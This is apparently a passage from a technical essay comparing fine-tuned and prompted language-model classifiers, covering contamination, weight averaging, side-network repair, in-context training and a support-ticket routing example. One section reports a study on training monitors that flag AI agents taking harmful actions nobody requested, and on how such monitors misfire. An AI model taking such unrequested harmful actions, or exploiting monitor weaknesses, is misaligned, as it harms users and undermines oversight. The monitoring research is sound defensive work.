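On AdvGLUE, GPT-3 scored 69.3% and RoBERTa scored 51.7%. If GPT-3 were no more accurate than RoBERTa on examples it had not memorized, it would have to have memorized 36% of the answers to reach its score. Some memorization is plausible, but that much would be surprising.

Contamination can also make a generalisation gap look small. If a model has seen both the ID and the OOD test sets, memorisation raises both scores, so similar scores need not mean that the model generalises. Fresh data, such as the 2022 product reviews on which Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT, are the best protection.

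Memorised test data could inflate the scores of zero-shot models. It would have helped them on conflict events, since the database ends in 2020, but they still did worse than the fine-tuned models. In the emotion study, the leading zero-shot systems trailed encoders trained on the target dataset by the most on GoEmotions, which would be unexpected if they had memorised its labels. Contamination is harder to rule out for Strands Decider 2B, a small decision model that was the best zero-shot system on GoEmotions, because Piccolo and colleagues could not tell whether its undocumented training data had included similar examples.

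Fine-tuned models can be contaminated too. That is why Piccolo and colleagues left two datasets out of every comparison with XLM-EMO.

### Test sets, prompts and training runs

The older comparisons relied heavily on test sets that fine-tuned models were likely to fail, such as HANS, PAWS, AdvGLUE and the OOD sets in BOSS. Nobody chose the emotion datasets for their difficulty to either kind of model, so they are a more neutral test, and the zero-shot systems still outperformed the transferred encoders on them.

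The effort put into each side also affects the comparison. In the conflict study, the fine-tuned models had 170,623 labelled incidents, while the zero-shot models had one list of categories. In Mosbach and colleagues' study, 32 RTE examples were too long to fit in the prompted models' input. A better prompt or a longer input could change the result of either study, just as the learning rate, checkpoint or random seed can change a fine-tuned model's result.

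The emotion study divided effort more evenly, with four prompts for each zero-shot system and three training runs for each encoder and dataset. Averaging over every possible source dataset makes the transferred encoders look worse than they might in practice, since an operator would try to choose a similar source. Piccolo and colleagues therefore also compared the systems using the best source for each test set, chosen in hindsight. Jev's average lead shrank to 7.1 points over tabularisai and 4.8 over XLM-EMO, and neither result was reliable enough to predict a lead on a new dataset. The study did not test a model trained on several sources at once, which might transfer better.

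## Ways to fine-tune without narrowing the model

A developer who needs the accuracy of fine-tuning can avoid some of its losses on other texts. In some cases it can help to train the output layer first, add adversarial examples, add inferences drawn by a prompted model, or choose a checkpoint using 50 labelled examples from the new source. Other methods are designed more directly to keep the original model's breadth.

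### Averaging the old and new weights

The simplest method needs only the weights before fine-tuning, θ₀, and the weights after it, θ₁. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, averaged them number by number:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, using a coefficient α that gives the original model at 0 and the fine-tuned one at 1. It requires no further training, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than either of the other two.

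Wortsman and colleagues tested the method mainly on CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions. CLIP classifies a photograph zero-shot by choosing the best match from captions such as "a photo of a lemon". They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and also tested it on five shifted sets, which included sketches and paintings of the same kinds of object.

| α | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on five shifted sets |
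|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| 0.25 | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| 0.75 | 87.0% | 74.1% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2% | 68.6% |

At α = 0.5, the averaged model beat both the original and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the new data. An operator with some labelled examples from the new source can test other values without any training. Accuracy on the original source is a weaker guide to choosing α, because ImageNet accuracy was highest for α between 0.6 and 0.7, where accuracy on the shifted sets was 1.4 to 2.5 points below its peak.

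The gain is easiest to explain when fine-tuning changes only the output layer, because averaging the weights then averages the two models' scores. Suppose that on a review, the fine-tuned model scores the right label 4 points above the wrong one, and the original model scores it 1 point below. At α = 0.5, the right label scores 1.5 points higher. On a tweet, the fine-tuned model might score the right label 1 point below the wrong one and the original might score it 2 points above, so the right label scores 0.5 points higher after averaging. Averaging works if each model is more confident where it is more accurate, a pattern Wortsman and colleagues found in their image models.

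With several layers, averaging weights is no longer the same as averaging scores, and it can fail completely. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn returns the input unchanged if the weights are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but always returns zero if they are averaged to (0, 0). Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random starting points does no better than guessing. A fine-tuned model usually stays close enough to its starting point for averaging the two to work.

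The original model must also be able to do the task. A model that answers in words has a useful zero-shot version to average with, but a BERT classifier with a new, random output layer does not. Evidence is mixed on how good the original must be. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that averaging made results worse on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs on which CLIP does poorly zero-shot. Wortsman and colleagues had found a gain of 6.2 points under shift on the same dataset, although their original model scored below 30%.

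Recent results outside language models are also mixed. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), an image-text model fine-tuned on one set of bird photographs correctly matched 71.6% of items in a held-out set. Averaging at α = 0.5 raised this to 82.3% without lowering accuracy on the original set. But for the speech recogniser in *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), every step towards the original weights raised the error rate on the main test. On a separate test set, the averaged model's error rate was 8.7%, between the 8.0% and 9.2% of the two models it combined.

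### Weight averaging in language models

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on seven tasks each. They tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least three.

Averaging at α = 0.5 reversed 76% of the damage on average and kept 97.5% of the accuracy on the fine-tuning task, but only 56% of the incidental gains on other benchmarks. The next table shows three cases in which the other benchmark is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MedQA contains medical exam questions, and Winogrande contains questions about what a word in a sentence refers to.

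| Model and fine-tuning task | Task: original | Task: fine-tuned | Task: averaged | GSM8K: original | GSM8K: fine-tuned | GSM8K: averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MedQA | 63.1% | 75.3% | 75.4% | 93.0% | 1.1% | 85.9% |
| Qwen, Winogrande | 63.9% | 89.7% | 85.8% | 93.0% | 57.1% | 91.7% |
| Llama, Winogrande | 52.1% | 84.4% | 77.2% | 72.2% | 69.6% | 69.7% |

The first row is close to ideal. Averaging restored most of the model's ability to do mathematics, so that ability must have survived fine-tuning in some form. In the third row, averaging lowered the task score by seven points and did not improve the GSM8K score. Even the typical loss matters for a classifier. One that keeps 97.5% of its 90% accuracy drops to 87.8% and makes over a fifth more errors.

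Most of these scores measure how much a model forgets other tasks. The closest to a test of domain shift is the Qwen model fine-tuned on RTE and tested on MNLI, since both are inference datasets. Averaging lowered its accuracy on RTE from 95.0% to 93.9% and raised it on MNLI from 82.0% to 84.6%, about the original model's score. Abro and Tahir treat differences below three points as insignificant, so this is only weak evidence that the image results also hold for language models.

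Their own method, DG-Hard, also starts from the two sets of weights. It splits the change in each weight matrix into patterns and removes the weak ones. For a square matrix, it keeps only patterns more than 2.86 times as strong as the median. This reversed 81% of the damage and kept 73% of the incidental gains, with almost the same accuracy on the fine-tuning task as averaging. Someone who runs the model only as a classifier has little use for the incidental gains, so plain averaging may work just as well for them.

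A variant for reasoning models averages the weights of an early and a late checkpoint from the same fine-tuning run. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested this on models trained on mathematics in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. The late checkpoint was better on a single attempt, but its answers were so alike that extra attempts helped less. The averaged model did better on single attempts and recovered almost all of the benefit of extra ones. For longer post-training, however, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) concludes that merging models "does not yet reliably mitigate forgetting".

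One fixed set of weights has to serve every input, so it may have to give up some accuracy on the task to recover other abilities. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, avoid this by leaving the fine-tuned weights alone and adding a small side network, which corrects the model's final vector h:

h_repaired = h + λ(x) · h_side

The gate λ(x) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the prompt. Training pushes it towards 0 on prompts from the fine-tuning task and towards 1 on general prompts. A second network generates the side network for each new fine-tuned model, based on how fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity on 150 general prompts.

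Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B to sort voice commands into seven intents reduced its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 56.1% to 1.8%. The repair raised it to 36.0%. Across six fine-tuned models, the repaired versions reached 93.4% of the original general score and kept 99.5% of the score on the fine-tuning task. Some of the gain in general scores may be new learning, because the side networks train on labelled general examples and the repaired models beat the originals on several benchmarks. The method would probably do little for a classifier that receives tickets about a new product, because those prompts would look like the fine-tuning task and the gate would stay nearly closed.

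### Training on many classification tasks

Developers can also broaden the training itself by including several classification tasks, each with its own prompt. Martin and Roger (2026) studied how well such training transfers in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion weights. Each training example contained a written rule and a text, and the model answered "1" if the text met the rule and "0" if it did not.

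One test measured how well a model detected when an AI agent had done something harmful that nobody had requested. Training on a different task, detecting whether a user was seeking help with a cyberattack, produced 75% of the improvement that training on agent transcripts did. For example, if the original model had a ROC-AUC of 0.80 and training on agent transcripts raised it to 0.92, training on the cyberattack task would raise it to 0.89. Training on less closely related tasks, such as judging film reviews, helped less.

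Data from a related task also helped when the developer had some examples of the target task. Accuracy on agent transcripts was still improving when the training set contained 14 times as many cyberattack examples as transcripts. Rewording the prompt or asking for "yes" or "no" instead of "1" or "0" did not change the trained model's performance. Training on single-digit answers even helped when the model reasoned before answering, raising Qwen3-8B's ROC-AUC in that mode from 0.84 to 0.94.

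But the trained models did not always follow a new prompt. After training on the cyberattack task, a model was asked "Is the user French?" about similar conversations. It kept answering "yes" to the harmful ones, though the original model had answered correctly. Martin and Roger call this failure "sticking". In a related failure, "overflowing", a model trained to flag only cyberattacks also flagged misinformation and questions about chemical weapons, which its prompt did not cover.

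Both failures resemble shortcut learning. If every training example has the same prompt, the prompt gives no information about the label, so training does not reward the model for reading it. Adding a second task with different texts may not be enough, because the model can tell from the text which rule applies. A safer design would probably pair the same text with several questions that have different answers. A support ticket could appear once with "Which department should handle this?" and again with "Is the customer asking for a refund?" Martin and Roger did not test this design.

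One team added general instruction-following data to the classification data. Shuffling the two together weakened the classifier, because the loss averages over all the tokens the model is trained to produce. The mixture had 3,000 classification answers of one token each and about 800 million tokens of general answers, so the classification answers made up less than one in 250,000 of those tokens.

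Training on all the classification data before the general data worked much better. It largely corrected sticking and overflowing, and only slightly reduced performance on the classification task. Giving the classification answers 125 times as much weight in the loss also reduced the dilution. The model being trained had written the general answers itself, so the second stage did not teach it a new style. Using another model's answers might give different results.

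The study covers few tasks and mostly one family of models. It shows that classification training can transfer to related questions, but it is weaker evidence of transfer to unrelated ones.

### Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt

A model fine-tuned in the ordinary way often becomes worse at using worked examples. This is a problem for an operator who wants to add newly labelled texts to the prompt instead of retraining. One remedy is to include worked examples in the fine-tuning data. Each training example then contains a few labelled texts C, followed by the text x that the model has to label, and training maximises

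E[log P_θ(y | C, x)]

The result depends on how the developer chooses C. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) compared random examples with the ones most similar to x. They tested four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on translation from English into four languages, with two test sets per language, for 32 configurations in total. They then grouped the test sentences by their similarity to the nearest example in the prompt.

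When models were trained with random examples, their accuracy barely changed with the similarity of the nearest example. With very similar examples, they did worse than models fine-tuned without any. A random example rarely helps with the text at hand, so training did little to teach the models to use one.

Models trained with similar examples had the opposite weakness. They used relevant examples well but were the least accurate fine-tuned models when no example in the prompt was similar to the input. They were also somewhat more likely to copy an answer from the prompt whether or not it was relevant. Malu and colleagues measured copying by shuffling the answers in the prompt so that each was paired with the wrong input, then checking whether the model repeated an answer attached to an unrelated input. Real prompts are not shuffled this way, so the test shows a tendency to copy but doesn't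 measure how often copying causes errors in practice.

Their remedy mixes the two kinds of prompt. Some training prompts contain only random examples, some only similar ones, and some a single similar example among random ones. The last kind teaches the model to pick out the relevant example. They also add paraphrases of x with the correct answer to some prompts, in case the training set contains no close match. Models trained this way were among the best at every level of similarity, and the results were stable when the shares of non-random prompts and paraphrases varied between 10% and 50%. The pattern was broadly similar for database queries and for turning requests in three languages into a formal representation. The exception was that similar examples did no harm on database queries when no close match existed, because the pool of examples was so small that many "similar" prompts were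 nearly random.

Malu and colleagues list as a limitation that none of these tasks is classification. Copying may do less harm in classification, since the nearest labelled ticket often belongs to the same department. But it could be a serious problem for two tickets that share most of their words, such as "I want to cancel my order" and "I don't want to cancel my order".

### A worked deployment choice

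Suppose a company has 5,000 labelled support tickets about headphones and will soon start selling smart speakers. It wants to send each ticket to the right department. It can fine-tune a classifier on the headphone tickets or prompt a general model with a description of each department. The accuracy figures below are assumed for illustration.

| System | Headphone tickets | Speaker tickets |
|---|---|---|
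| Fine-tuned classifier | 94% | 72% |
| Prompted model | 87% | 85% |

As with RoBERTa and GPT-3, the better choice depends on the share of unfamiliar texts. If q is the share of tickets about speakers, the expected accuracy in percent is 94 − 22q for the fine-tuned classifier and 87 − 2q for the prompted model. The classifier is therefore better only when fewer than 35% of tickets are about speakers.

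The company could also use both, sending headphone tickets to the classifier and speaker tickets to the prompted model. If customers choose their product from a menu, the routing might make almost no errors. Accuracy would then be 94 − 9q, at least as good as either system alone at every mix. If the company has to guess the product from the text and misroutes 10% of each kind, accuracy would be about 93.3 − 9.6q.

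| Share of speaker tickets | Fine-tuned | Prompted | Routing, 10% errors | Routing, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93.6% | 87.0% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| 10% | 91.8% | 86.8% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 89.6% | 86.6% | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| 35% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 83.0% | 86.0% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| 90% | 74.2% | 85.2% | 84.7% | 85.9% |

If 10% of tickets are routed incorrectly, the classifier alone is best until speakers write about 6% of tickets, routing is best from there to about 83%, and the prompted model alone is best above that. Routing also saves money. When speakers write 20% of tickets, the prompted model handles only 26% of the traffic, including tickets sent to it by mistake.

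The switching points depend heavily on the assumed accuracy on speaker tickets. If the prompted model led by only 5 points on those tickets, rather than 13, it would overtake the classifier at 58% rather than 35%. If instead a tenth of speaker tickets belonged to a department that handles no headphone tickets, the classifier could not choose that department, and its accuracy on speaker tickets would fall to about 65%. The prompted model would then overtake it at about 26%, assuming the prompted model's accuracy stayed the same.

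Averaging the weights would avoid the need for a router. If the averaged model scored 93% on headphones and 80% on speakers, it would beat the fine-tuned classifier when speakers made up more than 11% of tickets, and the prompted model when they made up less than 55%. Routing with a 10% error rate would still be slightly more accurate at every mix. Routing doesn't always require two separate models. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) notes that removing a LoRA adapter restores the original model exactly, so one language model could classify headphone tickets with the adapter on and speaker tickets with it off. On speaker tickets, it would be only as accurate as the original model, which may be less accurate than a larger commercial one.

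The company can replace the assumed figures with measured ones soon after launch. If it receives 10,000 tickets a month and 2% are about speakers, it will have 200 speaker tickets after the first month. By labelling them, it could estimate the 13-point difference between the two systems with a standard error of about four points, which is enough to tell which system is better on speakers.

More labelled data could change the choice again. If adding 1,000 labelled speaker tickets to the training data raised the classifier's accuracy on speakers to 88% and left it at 94% on headphones, the retrained classifier would score 94 − 6q. That is higher than the score from even error-free routing to the prompted model whenever there are any speaker tickets.
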